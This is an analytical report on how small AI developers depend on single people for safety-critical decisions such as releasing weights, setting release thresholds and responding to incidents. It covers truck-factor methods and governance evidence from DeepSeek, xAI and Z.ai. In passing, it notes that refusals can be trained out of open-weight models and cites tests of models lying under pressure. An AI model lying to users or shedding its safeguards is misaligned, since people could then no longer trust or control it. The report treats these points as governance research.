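# Key-person dependence in safety-critical decisions at small AI developers

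## Which decisions are safety-critical, and what it means to depend on one person

An organisation has a key-person dependence when it cannot make a decision, or cannot make it well, without one particular person. This is common in young companies of every kind, and insurers sell policies against it. At AI developers, it matters most for safety-critical decisions, which are those that can cause or prevent serious harm from an AI system. Examples include publishing a model, loosening one of its safeguards, and shutting down a service.

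A small AI developer is a company, nonprofit or volunteer project that builds AI models, or substantially modifies other people's, and has only a few people who can make safety decisions. Total staff is a poor guide to whether a developer is small in this sense. A firm with several hundred employees, only two of whom understand its safety tests, is about as small as a firm of five. This is why companies the size of DeepSeek and xAI can be included.

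### Why small developers matter now

Small companies can now build large models. VentureBeat reported that Arcee, an American firm of 30 people, trained its Trinity Large model in 33 days for about $20 million, out of total capital of just under $50 million. A small team can spend less by starting from an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters (the weights) anyone can download, then training it further and publishing the result under its own name. How much that team's decisions matter then depends largely on how good the best downloadable models are.

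The latest estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones, which users can reach only through the developer's own service, dates from 3 December 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days since a publicly available closed model first matched each leading open-weight model's score on a common index of benchmarks. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag grows each day until someone releases a better open-weight model. Kimi's was 64 days when its weights came out in November. Raschka notes that laboratories may also have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

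Other measures mostly give a longer lag. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an average gap in general ability of around three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026, so the gap is not obviously closing. Open models trail further in hacking, which bears more directly on safety than general ability does. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives that figure for October 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests models, found a lag of four to seven months in July of that year, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Public scores may also understate the lag. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier comparison across 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones, whose questions outsiders cannot see. A reasonable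 working figure is three to four months in general ability and about half a year in hacking. A lag of that size behind the most capable public models makes the leading open-weight models frontier-adjacent.

Not every small team can make full use of open-weight models, since running and retraining the largest ones takes a lot of computing power. Many small releases also hardly matter for safety. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, written jointly by the governance group Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.ai, recommend only light measures for models well below the frontier, because a model that offers only what is already easy to get elsewhere adds little risk. This seems right, and it means most hobby projects need only light measures. But at a small developer, one engineer may have to judge whether a model is that far below the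 frontier, and Tse and colleagues acknowledge that most current evaluations do not systematically compare a model with the alternatives.

### Five decisions, and which of them anyone can take back

The decisions at issue are these:

1. Releasing a model's weights. This is irreversible.
2. Setting the test result that would stop a release. A developer can revise the rule at any time, but not for a model it has already released.
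3. Changing the prompts or filters of a live system. The setting is reversible within minutes; whatever the system did in the meantime is not.
4. Responding to an incident. A shutdown is reversible and a delay is not.
5. Holding the credentials for the weights and the publishing accounts. A developer can replace a stolen key, but it cannot retrieve what the thief published with it.

Holding credentials is a standing arrangement more than a decision, but it belongs on the list because it determines who is able to carry out the other decisions.

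A developer that keeps a model closed can still release its weights later, but a release is almost impossible to reverse. While the developer hosts the model itself, it can watch for misuse, repair safeguards, cut off a user or withdraw the model altogether. AISI describes these options as permanently lost once the weights are out. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) found that DeepSeek OCR, a fairly small model, was downloaded 302,000 times in its first week and 1.3 million times in its first two. Those figures count requests to the hosting site Hugging Face, many of them automatic, so the number of separate copies is surely lower. Even so, a single copy on a private disk is enough to put the model back into circulation.

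After an open release, outsiders can often remove a model's trained refusals with a little further training, and one competent team can republish the modified model for people who couldn't have made it themselves. Whoever approves the release is therefore, in practice, also approving a version without those safeguards.

A developer can at least postpone the irreversible step of releasing a model's weights. According to Tse and colleagues, some of whom work at Z.ai, the company did this with GLM-5.3 in August 2026. It first let vetted security partners try the model in controlled settings, then widened access through its own service, and released the weights only after the safety evaluations were complete. Until then, Z.ai could still have decided not to release them.

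Deciding which test result would stop a release affects every release that follows. Tse and colleagues argue that the bar should be stricter for open weights than for a hosted model, and that testers should measure what a well-resourced outsider could get out of the model after retraining it, not how it behaves as shipped. They recommend weighing four things together instead of testing each separately: where people will run the model, who might misuse it, what it can do, and how much harm society could absorb. That may be sound advice about risk, but it makes a small team depend more on the person who makes the judgment, because that person's reasoning is harder to hand over than a fixed number in a document.

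Mistakes in live systems are easier to reverse. If a new filter lets dangerous requests through, someone can restore the old one. The damage depends on how long that takes, so incident response depends heavily on whether the right person is available. With open weights, the developer can do much less in an incident. It can publish a corrected version, but this takes effect only where downstream users choose to install it.

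*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), a paper on who controls decisions at AI laboratories, concludes that an irreversible decision can be controlled only if someone can prevent or limit it beforehand. It adds that a release is the last of potentially hundreds of decisions, including which evaluations to run and which incidents to class as minor. If a developer depends on one person for a small, reversible choice in March, that choice can therefore determine an irreversible one in June.

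### Authority, knowledge and access

A developer can depend on one person's authority, knowledge or access. It depends on their authority when only that person is allowed to make a decision, and on their knowledge when only they understand the tests or the system well enough to decide sensibly. It depends on their access when only they hold the passwords and keys needed to carry the decision out.

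These kinds of dependence can easily occur separately. Suppose three engineers at a company can run and interpret the safety tests and two of them can publish to the company's account, but the rules require the founder's approval and the founder is in hospital. This is dependence on authority alone, and it is the easiest kind to fix, because a single written sentence could give someone else the power to approve.

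Suppose a committee of three votes on releases and all three members have the access needed to carry one out, but only one engineer can tell whether a low score on a test for dangerous biological knowledge means that the model lacks that knowledge or that the test software is broken. If that engineer leaves, the committee can still vote, but it won't know what the score means. Or suppose everyone at a company understands why last night's filter change was a mistake, and any of them may order it undone, but the only person with the administrator's login is on a plane, so nobody else can undo it.

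A team usually notices when it lacks the authority or access to carry out a decision, because it cannot proceed. Being unable to release a model does little harm, but being unable to shut one down may do a lot. A team that lacks knowledge can still proceed, and may not discover the problem until after it has made a bad decision that looked just like a good one. The definition of key-person dependence therefore covers decisions that a team cannot make well, along with those it cannot make at all.

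Rosenbacke and colleagues use a related scheme, in which the people who control an AI system need information, authority, independence and time. They treat the ability to monitor or stop the system as a separate, technical matter. That division is reasonable at a large laboratory, where an executive who orders a shutdown can assume that someone on shift will carry it out. A small developer may have no one on shift, so who has the login matters alongside who has the information and authority. Independence and time also matter, but they affect whether a person who can decide is free to decide well, and a team can lack both without depending on any one individual.

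### One accountable person, or one irreplaceable person

It would be a mistake for a developer never to let a decision rest with one person. Rosenbacke and colleagues want every consequential decision to have an identifiable owner, a person with defined authority whom others can later ask why they made it. They rule out a committee or a job title as a substitute, reasoning that responsibility spread across a committee tends to disappear.

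Large companies have been slow to designate who owns their risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the safety frameworks of twelve AI companies, meaning their written rules on which risks they test for, which results stop a release and who decides. Only Microsoft explicitly designated risk owners, and nine of the twelve scored 25% or less on this criterion. Anthropic had a Responsible Scaling Officer, but its framework did not specify whether that officer owned the risks or advised those who did. A five-person company where everybody knows that the founder decides may do better on this one measure than a much larger company.

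A person can be accountable for a decision, meaning they answer for it, without being the only one who could make it. One test is whether someone else could make the next decision to the same standard if that person were absent without warning for two weeks. If so, the developer has an accountable person but no key-person dependence. Developers that pass this test usually have a deputy, a named person with all the authority, knowledge and access needed to decide when the usual decision-maker cannot.

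The opposite case, in which a person is irreplaceable but not accountable for anything, is easier to overlook. An example is an engineer whose test results everyone relies on but whose name isn't on any approval.

### An invented example: the twelve-person developer

A hypothetical company has twelve people, none of whom has a deputy. It takes a leading open-weight model, trains it further for programming work, publishes the new weights for anyone to download, and runs the model as a paid service on its own machines. The founder approves every release. One safety engineer wrote all the safety tests, runs them alone and sends the founder a one-page summary. Two service engineers keep the paid service running. Of the other eight, six train models, one looks after customers and one handles money and contracts.

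| Decision | Who may decide | Who understands it well enough | Who can carry it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release weights | Founder | Safety engineer | Founder |
| Set the result that stops a release | Founder | Safety engineer | Safety engineer |
| Change the live prompts or filters | Either service engineer | Both service engineers | Both service engineers |
| Respond to an incident | Founder | Safety engineer | Both service engineers |
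| Issue or cancel credentials | Founder | Founder and both service engineers | Founder |

Its truck factor, the smallest number of people whose loss would stall a project, is one. Only the live filters do not depend on a single person, though either service engineer can change them without asking anyone.

A release formally requires the safety engineer to test the model and the founder to approve it. The founder cannot rerun the tests or judge whether they are good, so the approval adds very little checking. If the founder is out of reach, no model can be released and nobody can cancel a stolen publishing key. But the founder has the authority and the password to publish, so the next release can go ahead on schedule even if the safety engineer is gone.

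## How dependence is measured in code and model repositories

The invented twelve-person developer has a truck factor of one because the founder and the safety engineer can each do something that nobody else there can. This is easy to see from a list of who does what, but outsiders rarely get one. Researchers instead estimate truck factors from the history that most software projects keep of who changed which file and when. Programmers call each saved set of changes a commit, and the files together with their history a repository.

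In 1994, a US government employee asked on the Python mailing list whether the programming language would survive the loss of its creator, Guido van Rossum. People at a meeting had just named this risk as their main objection to using Python. Avelino, Passos and colleagues (2016) retell the story in *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors* and propose a way to measure such dependence, which later researchers have used widely.

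### Estimating a truck factor, step by step

A program first lists the source files in the latest version of a project, leaving out documentation, images and code copied from elsewhere. It merges accounts that seem to belong to one person, such as two names with the same email address. It traces every change to each file, then identifies each file's authors. Finally, it removes authors one at a time until too few files have an author left.

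An author in this sense is someone who could probably maintain the file from now on, whether or not they created it. Everyone who has changed a file gets a score for it:

score = 3.293 + 1.098 × F + 0.164 × D − 0.321 × ln(1 + C)

F is 1 if the person created the file and 0 if not. D is the number of changes that person has made to it, and C is the number everyone else has made. Because C is inside a logarithm, the hundredth change by other people lowers the score far less than the first. Creating a file adds almost as much to the score as making seven later changes. To count as an author, a person needs a score of at least 3.293 and more than 75% of the highest score anyone has for that file.

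Suppose Ruth created a file and has changed it four times, Omar has changed it six times, and Jan has changed it once. Ruth scores 4.38, Omar 3.70 and Jan 2.69. Omar's score is 85% of Ruth's, so both are authors. Jan's is too low on both tests.

Now suppose the whole project has ten files. Ruth is an author of files 1 to 6, Omar of files 5 to 8, and Jan of files 9 and 10. The program repeatedly removes whoever is an author of the most files, and stops when fewer than half the files have an author.

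| Step | Authors left | Files that still have an author |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Ruth, Omar, Jan | 10 of 10 |
| Remove Ruth | Omar, Jan | 6 of 10 |
| Remove Omar | Jan | 2 of 10, so stop |

The program has removed two people, so the truck factor is two. The cut-off at half rests on the assumption that a project in this state will be seriously delayed or fail.

Small differences in authorship can change the result. If Ruth were the only author of files 5 and 6, removing her would leave four files with an author, and the truck factor would be one. If Omar shared one of those two files with her, five would remain. The truck factor would be two again, because the count has to fall below half and five is exactly half. The procedure also doesn't try every combination of people, so it sometimes removes more of them than it needs to.

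A bigger problem for safety is that the program counts every file equally. Suppose only Jan can maintain file 10, which holds the tests used to decide whether a model is safe to release. The program stops before it simulates losing Jan, so it reports a truck factor of two for the project even though the truck factor of its safety testing is one.

### What the method found in ordinary software

In 2015 Avelino and colleagues applied the method to 133 popular projects on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. Of these projects, 122 had more than 30 developers. The truck factor was one in 34% of the projects and two in another 31%. Linux had the highest, at 57. The figures are old, but they showed that a project can have many contributors and still have very few people who know its code.

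The choice of files can greatly change the result. Homebrew, a program that installs other software on Macs, scored 250 when the analysis included its thousands of short installation recipes, contributed by many people. It scored two without them.

Avelino and colleagues also asked the projects' developers about the results. Among projects whose developers gave a clear answer, those from 84% agreed at least partly that the method had found the main developers. Those from only 53% agreed at least partly that losing these people would put the project in trouble, and most of those who disagreed said that others could take over. So the method seems better at finding the main developers than at predicting what happens without them.

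Some developers complained that the list named people who had stopped working on the code long ago. The formula makes this likely because someone who created a file and changed it once still counts as an author until a colleague has changed it twelve times.

Nourry, Kondo and colleagues (2024), in *Myth*, ran the same tool on a much larger sample of 36,464 GitHub projects, each with at least ten contributors, and similarly found that most relied on a single core developer. Losing that developer is common. Of the projects that had lost their whole core team, 27% attracted a new core developer.

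Later versions of the method score expertise differently. The tool in *Knowledge Islands* (2024) keeps the removal procedure but estimates expertise from who created the file, the file's size, how many lines a person added and how long ago that person last changed it. Earlier tests had found this score more accurate, but it can also produce very different truck factors. *The Impact of Generative AI on Code Expertise Models* (Cury and Avelino, 2025) reports a truck factor of 604 for Linux and 455 for Rails, a toolkit for building websites, which had scored nine in 2015. Both projects had another decade of history by then, and the 2015 figure for Linux left out its hardware drivers. Growth alone is unlikely to explain the fiftyfold rise for Rails, so a truck factor is hard to interpret without its date and method.

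### Figures for AI software

The best-known figures for AI projects come from a simpler count, the smallest number of people who together made half of all commits. *Characterising Open Source Co-opetition in Company-Hosted Open Source Software Projects* (Osborne, Ye and colleagues, 2024) reports this count for PyTorch and TensorFlow, which developers use to build and train models, and for Transformers, which they use to download, adapt and run them. The data end on 12 September 2022 and cover only people with at least five commits. The researchers first removed commits by automated accounts, which made up 28% of TensorFlow's commits.

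| Project | People behind half the commits (to September 2022) | People behind half the net lines of code (to September 2022) | File-based truck factor (Cury and Avelino) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | 43 | 22 | not calculated |
| TensorFlow | 78 | 34 | 149 |
| Transformers | 5 | 4 | not calculated |
| AutoGPT, a tool for running AI agents | not calculated | not calculated | 6 |

Of these projects, Transformers is the closest to the work of a small developer. Its owner, Hugging Face, had about 120 employees at the time, while Meta and Google, which ran PyTorch and TensorFlow, had tens of thousands or more. The count for Transformers is now four years old, and the project has probably changed a good deal since.

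Even a project that relies on many people can depend on a single employer. Meta's staff made 84% of company commits to PyTorch, and Google's made 85% of those to TensorFlow. A project that relies on 43 people at the same company can withstand one resignation, but a single budget decision could move most of them to other work.

### Who publishes models

Release decisions concern models, so model repositories matter as well as code libraries. Hugging Face also runs the main site for sharing models, where each model has its own repository. Castaño, Franch and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing the Evolution and Maintenance of ML Models on Hugging Face*, examined more than 380,000 models in November 2023 and found a median of one author per model and a mean of 1.18. Osborne, Ding and Kirk (2024), in *The AI Community Building the Future?*, used data from October 2023 and found that 87% of model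 repositories had one contributor. About 89% of developers had never worked on a model repository with anyone else.

Most of these models hardly matter, since about 70% had no downloads and 1% accounted for 99% of downloads. The popular ones also tend to have more authors. Castaño and colleagues identified a group of about 580 frequent collaborators whose models attracted 40% of the site's popularity and averaged 8.6 authors each.

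An author count can also fall far short of the number of people who built a model. More than 1,000 volunteers helped develop BLOOM, a large multilingual language model released in 2022. Osborne, Ding and Kirk found 18 people who had committed to its repository, and Castaño and colleagues found 22, probably because the two teams handled duplicate accounts differently. A model repository mostly records who uploaded and edited the files, so a single author may be a hobbyist working alone or the one engineer who uploads the files for a company of fifty. Both possibilities matter for a small developer, since the engineer who uploads the files may be the only person able to do it.

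### What downloads add, and what they miss

Downloads give some idea of which publishers matter. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) used Hugging Face's internal records from June 2020 to August 2025, counting at most one download per user per day and excluding models with fewer than 200 total downloads. Accounts with no organisation attached received 16.5% of downloads up to the end of 2022, 34.0% in 2023, 39.6% in 2024 and 38.7% in the first eight months of 2025. Companies' share fell from 69.2% to 37.0% over the same period. Most of the growth in the unaffiliated share came in 2023, after Stable Diffusion gave hobbyists an image generator worth adapting, and the share had levelled off by 2025.

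A few individuals reach a large audience. The personal accounts Bingsu and lllyasviel, both known for image tools, received 5.3% and 4.7% of downloads over the whole period, compared with 6.5% for Google. This measure ignores models more than a year old. In its spring 2026 review of open-source AI, Hugging Face (2026) argues that individuals and small groups who compress, adapt and repost other people's models now have a real influence on what ordinary users can run.

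That review also attributes 49.6% of all downloads to the 200 most popular models. In Longpre and colleagues' data, that share belongs to the 2,875 models that reached the top 200 in at least one week. Downloads are concentrated, but less so than the review suggests.

Downloads are a poor measure of use and a worse one of risk. Some are automatic, and a single download by a company may serve a million customers. When someone posts a compressed copy of a model, its downloads normally count toward that person's total, even if another team made every decision about the model's safeguards. An account listed as unaffiliated may also belong to someone who works for a company. Osborne, Ding and Kirk noticed that one individual behind several of the most widely used models worked for Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion.

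The median model downloaded in 2025 was also small, with 406 million parameters, which means much of this activity involves models far below the frontier. But size is an imperfect guide to risk, because a small image generator can make fake sexual pictures of real people.

The download figures show that people acting outside any organisation publish a large share of the models others use, but not how many of those publishers have a colleague who checks their work or who could withdraw a model if the publisher were ill.

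### When AI writes the code

All the code-based measures assume that people understand what they commit. This was never entirely true, and AI makes it less so. To estimate how much this could matter, Cury and Avelino searched GitHub in November 2024 for source files containing links to shared ChatGPT conversations, then compared the code in each conversation with the code the developer had committed. On average, 39% of the code was an exact copy.

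The study then recalculated the truck factor of 24 popular projects under five scenarios, in which AI had contributed to 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% or 50% of each developer's files. In the affected files, 39% of the lines a developer had added no longer counted towards that developer's score. Of the 120 resulting truck factors, 87 differed from the original, and 86 of those were lower, with a median fall of two people. TensorFlow's truck factor fell from 149 to 144 in the 50% scenario, while AutoGPT's stayed at six in all five.

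The simulation only takes credit away, so the fall in the numbers is unsurprising. The more useful finding is that most truck factors changed even though the average expertise score dropped by only about 4% with half the files affected. The simulation assumes that developers know less about code they have copied, but cannot test this. The researchers support the assumption mainly with studies of students.

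The 39% dates from when developers pasted in snippets by hand, so it is probably too low for a team whose AI agents write whole files. If an agent commits under the name of the engineer who started it, the usual method credits that engineer with code they may never have read, and the estimated truck factor is too high. But AI can also explain unfamiliar code to a newcomer, which may make losing the code's author less serious. The simulation leaves this out, and the net effect is unclear.

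### Commits show who writes, not who decides

A commit is fair evidence that someone knows part of the code and has access to the repository, but it is no evidence that they may approve or stop a release. This is the main limit of commit data, and it would remain even if every commit were handwritten.

In September 2022, Meta transferred PyTorch to the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts shared software, and a board with members from nine companies began governing it. The transfer changed who had authority over PyTorch but not its past commits, so any truck factor calculated from those commits would have stayed the same.

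Many people contribute to Hugging Face's own projects, but the company makes the decisions. A developer interviewed by Osborne, Ye and colleagues said the company changed the licence of its software for serving models without consulting outside contributors. The developer's start-up could not have foreseen this from commit counts, and it stopped contributing to Hugging Face's projects after the change.

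The same gap would appear at the twelve-person developer. Six of its staff train models and presumably write most of the code, so the file-based method might well give a truck factor of three or four. The safety engineer's tests would barely affect the result because they would be a small fraction of the files. On Hugging Face, the published model's only author would be the founder, who uploads the weights but cannot run the safety tests.

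### Counting people decision by decision

A more direct measure is to count, for each decision, how many people have the authority to make it, how many have the knowledge and how many have the access. The smallest count shows where the decision depends on the fewest people. The counts for the twelve-person developer are as follows.

| Decision | Authority | Knowledge | Access | Smallest count | People with all three |
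|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release weights | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Set the result that stops a release | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Change the live prompts or filters | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Respond to an incident | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Issue or cancel credentials | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Four of the five decisions have a smallest count of one, but for different reasons. Three people know how to cancel a stolen key, but only the founder has the permission and the login to do it. Giving both to the two service engineers would take an afternoon and raise the smallest count to three. The count for responding to an incident is harder to raise. If the founder authorised a service engineer to respond, two people would have authority, but the smallest count would still be one because only the safety engineer understands the problem well enough.

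The last column helps because the smallest count can make a decision look less fragile than it is. A zero in that column means that nobody can handle the decision alone, so several particular people must be available at once. Suppose each person is unreachable on one day in ten, independently of the others. Someone who can change the filters is then available on 99% of days, and someone who can cancel a credential on 90%. The founder and the safety engineer are both available for a properly tested release on 81% of days, though the founder can publish without the engineer. An incident needs those two and at least one service engineer, a combination available on about 80% of days. Real absences cluster around holidays and company trips, so the 99% figure is optimistic.

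The authority count needs a small correction where a rule requires more than one person to approve. If only two people may approve a release and both must, losing either one blocks it, so the count should be one. In general, if *n* people may approve a decision and *k* of them must, the count is *n* − *k* + 1, the smallest number of people whose loss would block it.

Knowledge is the hardest column to fill in accurately. Colleagues may believe they could interpret the safety tests because they have read the summaries. A stricter rule would count only people who have recently run the tests themselves and explained a result that wasn't obvious. The same applies to access, because a login that nobody has tried since last year may no longer work.

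The number of people who may stop a release is much harder for an outsider to measure than a truck factor, because it is usually known only inside the company. Anyone can download a commit history, which is how Nourry and colleagues could cover 36,464 projects. To estimate how many people may stop a release, an outsider has to rely on safety frameworks, job titles and public statements, which mostly show who has authority and seldom show who understands the tests or has the password.

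## Who makes safety decisions at small AI companies

Little public evidence shows who can approve or stop a release at a small developer. What exists comes mostly from leaked remarks, anonymous insiders, a few company documents and one survey, and it covers DeepSeek, xAI, Z.ai and Mistral best. All four have far more staff than the invented twelve-person developer, and xAI is a large company. But each either appears to have few people making safety decisions or discloses too little for outsiders to tell.

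### DeepSeek: a founder without a deputy

DeepSeek publishes the weights of its main models, so it cannot take those releases back. *DeepSeek Before V4* (2026), an unsigned English summary of a Chinese article from around March 2026, reports that the company has about 200 staff and no second-in-command. It describes a research team of just over 100 people with only two levels, the founder, Liang Wenfeng, and everyone else. The summary identifies neither the original outlet nor a source for this claim, so it is second-hand evidence about something only insiders could know for certain.

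Liang has described the company in much the same way. Royle (2026), in *Despite China’s 996 culture, DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng says his workers don’t*, quotes him telling a meeting, "We don't really have an organization." He added that a shared vision, which nobody has ever written down, holds the company together. Royle describes the audience as staff, but the people asking questions were investors, and a founder has some reason to make his company sound harmonious to them.

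These remarks come from a leaked transcript that spread online in July 2026. Fan and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*, describe the viral comments only as "widely attributed" to Liang. They also report that DeepSeek suspended a funding round within days, which fits a real leak somewhat better than a forgery. The Chinese article appeared about four months before the leak, so it could not have drawn on the transcript. Because the article and the transcript agree, both are more believable.

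The lack of a deputy would matter less if the staff made decisions together, and Liang claims they do. He told the investors that he looks for consensus and pushes a project only when staff already broadly agree on it. But he distinguished between projects that researchers choose themselves and work that the company assigns from the top, which he wants to limit to half of their time. His example of assigned work was the release of V4, the company's main model of 2026. So DeepSeek's leadership probably directs its releases, even if researchers largely direct their own research.

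ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* (2026), which translates reporting by the Chinese news site 36Kr, gives a less harmonious account of DeepSeek. The company had a serious training failure in mid-2025. An unnamed insider told 36Kr that staff disagreed at the time about the direction of training, that Liang made demands of his own, and that compromise was difficult in practice. If this is right, staff do not simply obey Liang, but the company may lack an agreed way to settle disputes with him.

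None of these accounts describes a safety decision, so conclusions about DeepSeek's safety decisions must be inferred from how the company runs in general. DeepSeek probably depends on Liang more for authority than for technical knowledge. He attends every team's meetings, and most weekly meetings are open to other teams, so many people should understand how the models work. It is unclear how many of them could interpret a test for dangerous capabilities, or who holds the credentials needed to publish the weights.

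The structure may also have changed since. Liang told the investors that he had begun to reorganise the company into departments, some with a stricter hierarchy, because some work could no longer progress without one. DeepSeek could have a deputy by now without announcing it.

### Who could overrule Liang

Liang's ownership makes him hard to overrule. DIGITIMES's *DeepSeek lifts capital by 50%, founder secures veto stake ahead of funding* reports from registry filings that he raised his direct stake from 1% to 34% in April 2026 by taking up all of a 5 million yuan (about $700,000) increase in the company's registered capital. Chinese company law requires two-thirds of the votes for major changes, such as amending a company's articles, so a shareholder with more than a third can block them. Liang already ran DeepSeek when his direct stake was 1%, so a registered share can reveal little about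 who is in charge.

The 34% figure is probably out of date because DeepSeek has since raised a lot of money. The Standard's *China's DeepSeek closes over US$7 billion funding with unusual deal structure* relays The Information's report on the first round, which closed in June. Investors reportedly put their money into a partnership that Liang manages instead of into DeepSeek itself, and they received no votes. The only exception was China's national AI fund, which invested directly. Reuters could not immediately verify these terms, but Jiang and Chen, in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding secures Liang Wenfeng’s grip as China’s AI rivalry*, also conclude that leading the round kept Liang in control. Sacra, an investment-research firm, estimates that he contributed about 20 billion of the roughly 50 billion yuan raised. It also cites a Crunchbase report of another round, worth $15.9 billion,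 in October.

Investors without votes have little formal power to make a founder delay a release, and are poorly placed to appoint a replacement if the founder falls ill. In an ordinary company, a board that answers to several large shareholders might do both, but few boards would know enough about a model to judge whether it was safe.

### xAI: a small safety team in a large company

xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, was valued at about $250 billion when SpaceX bought it in February 2026. Its AI safety team had just two or three people for most of 2025, according to *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users, but led to Grok*, a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin. The team was responsible for preventing major harms, such as users building cyberweapons. Similar teams at OpenAI and other rivals had dozens of people. The xAI figure comes from two people whom the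 reporters do not name, and xAI did not respond to a detailed request for comment.

This number leaves out some people who worked on Grok's safety. A few senior leaders oversaw product safety, AI safety and the model's behaviour, although three of them announced in early December that they were leaving. The social network X, where many people use Grok, also had its own safety teams, but two insiders told the reporters that these teams struggled to work out which xAI team to contact with their concerns.

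The team may well be larger now, because xAI advertised new safety jobs after Grok produced many sexualised images of real people in the winter of 2025–26.

A small team does not prove key-person dependence, because what people are allowed to decide matters more than how many there are. Three people who can each run the tests and stop a release are safer than thirty who all wait for one executive. xAI's safety framework is therefore more useful than a headcount for assessing this dependence.

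xAI's framework, last updated on 30 December 2025, sets two numerical limits for releasing a model (xAI, 2025). The model must answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and it must be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. But xAI adds that the expected benefits of a release may sometimes outweigh the risks that a benchmark identifies. The decision would then depend on someone's judgement instead of a numerical limit, and xAI does not specify whose.

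xAI assigns responsibility for particular risks to "risk owners", but it neither names them nor gives their number or job titles. The risk owners have to reduce the risks, watch for incidents and carry out regular audits of whether the company follows the framework. Unless they audit one another, they check their own work. In an emergency, xAI may shut a system down temporarily, but the framework does not identify who would give the order, and it names no deputy.

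xAI states that the framework complies with California's law on frontier AI, which requires large developers to describe their internal governance. Outsiders can therefore read a framework that a company wrote under a legal duty and still not learn who can stop a release.

### How the AI Safety Index was made

The summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI.

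The institute's staff collected public documents up to 3 June and emailed the companies a 35-question survey. They gave the evidence to seven outside experts, who graded each company from A to F in the areas they knew about. The experts could decide how much weight to give each indicator. The institute then averaged their grades within each area, and averaged the six area grades to get each company's overall grade.

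Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered the survey, while xAI, DeepSeek, Mistral and Alibaba Cloud did not. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral were also the only companies to fail overall. Not answering may have lowered their grades, or companies with little to report may have been less willing to answer.

| Company | Governance grade | Safety framework grade | Had published its own framework | Answered the survey |
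|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | F | D− | No | Yes |
| xAI | F | D | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek | F | F | No | No |
| Mistral | F | F | No | No |

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long called for aggressive action against catastrophic risk, and that several of the experts share its concerns. These views may have made the grades harsher, but they should have much less effect on factual findings, such as whether a company has published a framework.

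### What the governance grades measure

The four failing grades for governance are weaker evidence about release decisions than they seem. One of the four governance indicators covers a company's legal structure, such as whether the law binds it to a public purpose, and the other three cover whistleblowing. A company could therefore fail even if it had a clearly responsible decision-maker and a well-prepared deputy.

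The Future of Life Institute scored the quality of whistleblowing policies from 0 to 10 and gave no points for information it could not find. DeepSeek and Z.ai both averaged zero. Z.ai had skipped that part of the survey, and Mistral says it has a formal policy but has not published it. The experts disagreed about how to treat such gaps. Some found little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation against a whistleblower at these companies.

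The grades for safety frameworks bear more directly on who decides, because they cover who owns each risk, who gives advice and who oversees the process. The experts criticised xAI for having no defined decision-making authority and no advisory, audit or oversight body. They relied on xAI's August 2025 framework, but the December version did not fix the problem.

DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral had no frameworks of their own to grade, though all three had signed general commitments. DeepSeek and Z.ai had signed a Chinese commitment that asks each company to designate a leader responsible for AI safety. Mistral had signed the commitments from the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, which ask companies to assign roles and responsibilities. These commitments suggest that somebody at each company should be in charge of safety, but they do not show who that is or whether that person can stop a release.

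Some larger companies are more specific. Meta's framework gives its Chief AI Officer the power to approve a release, and a Director of Alignment and Risk carries out the risk assessments. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether to approve a risk report, and they must share the decision with the board. But the institute could not tell which body inside Google DeepMind, if any, can halt a release independently of the company's executives.

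The institute acknowledges that it cannot easily distinguish a company with poor practices from one that merely discloses little, and that it cannot verify what companies tell it. So a low grade is a good reason to ask a company who makes its release decisions but does not show that one person makes them alone.

### Z.ai's answer about its staff

Z.ai, a Beijing company also known as Zhipu, was the only company to answer the survey's question about safety staff with a number. It reported "10+" full-time technical staff in a team called the Safety Center. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams but did not give their sizes.

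Z.ai's figure of ten is several times the number reported for xAI, but the two are hard to compare. Z.ai supplied its own figure, which dates from 2026, while xAI's comes from unnamed people and describes 2025. The teams may also do different work. The survey question was about teams that focus mainly on technical safety research, but Z.ai described a team that works on immediate product safety, such as filters and defences against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards).

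Even a team of ten can lack expertise in some areas. The survey also asked whether companies had trained their latest model to be good at dangerous tasks before release, to see how much harm it could do. Z.ai had done this, but it listed only deception and autonomous behaviour, not biology or hacking. The team may have lacked the specialists for those tests, or it may have had other priorities. The framework that Z.ai staff later co-wrote with Concordia AI recommends this kind of testing for open-weight models, so the company's practice may have improved since.

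Z.ai's answers also show that a company can have rules it does not publish. Z.ai told the institute that it has a formal emergency plan and a written policy of notifying a regulator if tests show that a model exceeds the company's limit for unacceptable risk. The policy implies that Z.ai has set such a limit and that somebody decides when a model has crossed it. The survey had no question about who makes that decision. The ten or more staff might be able to stop a release themselves, or might only advise one executive who can.

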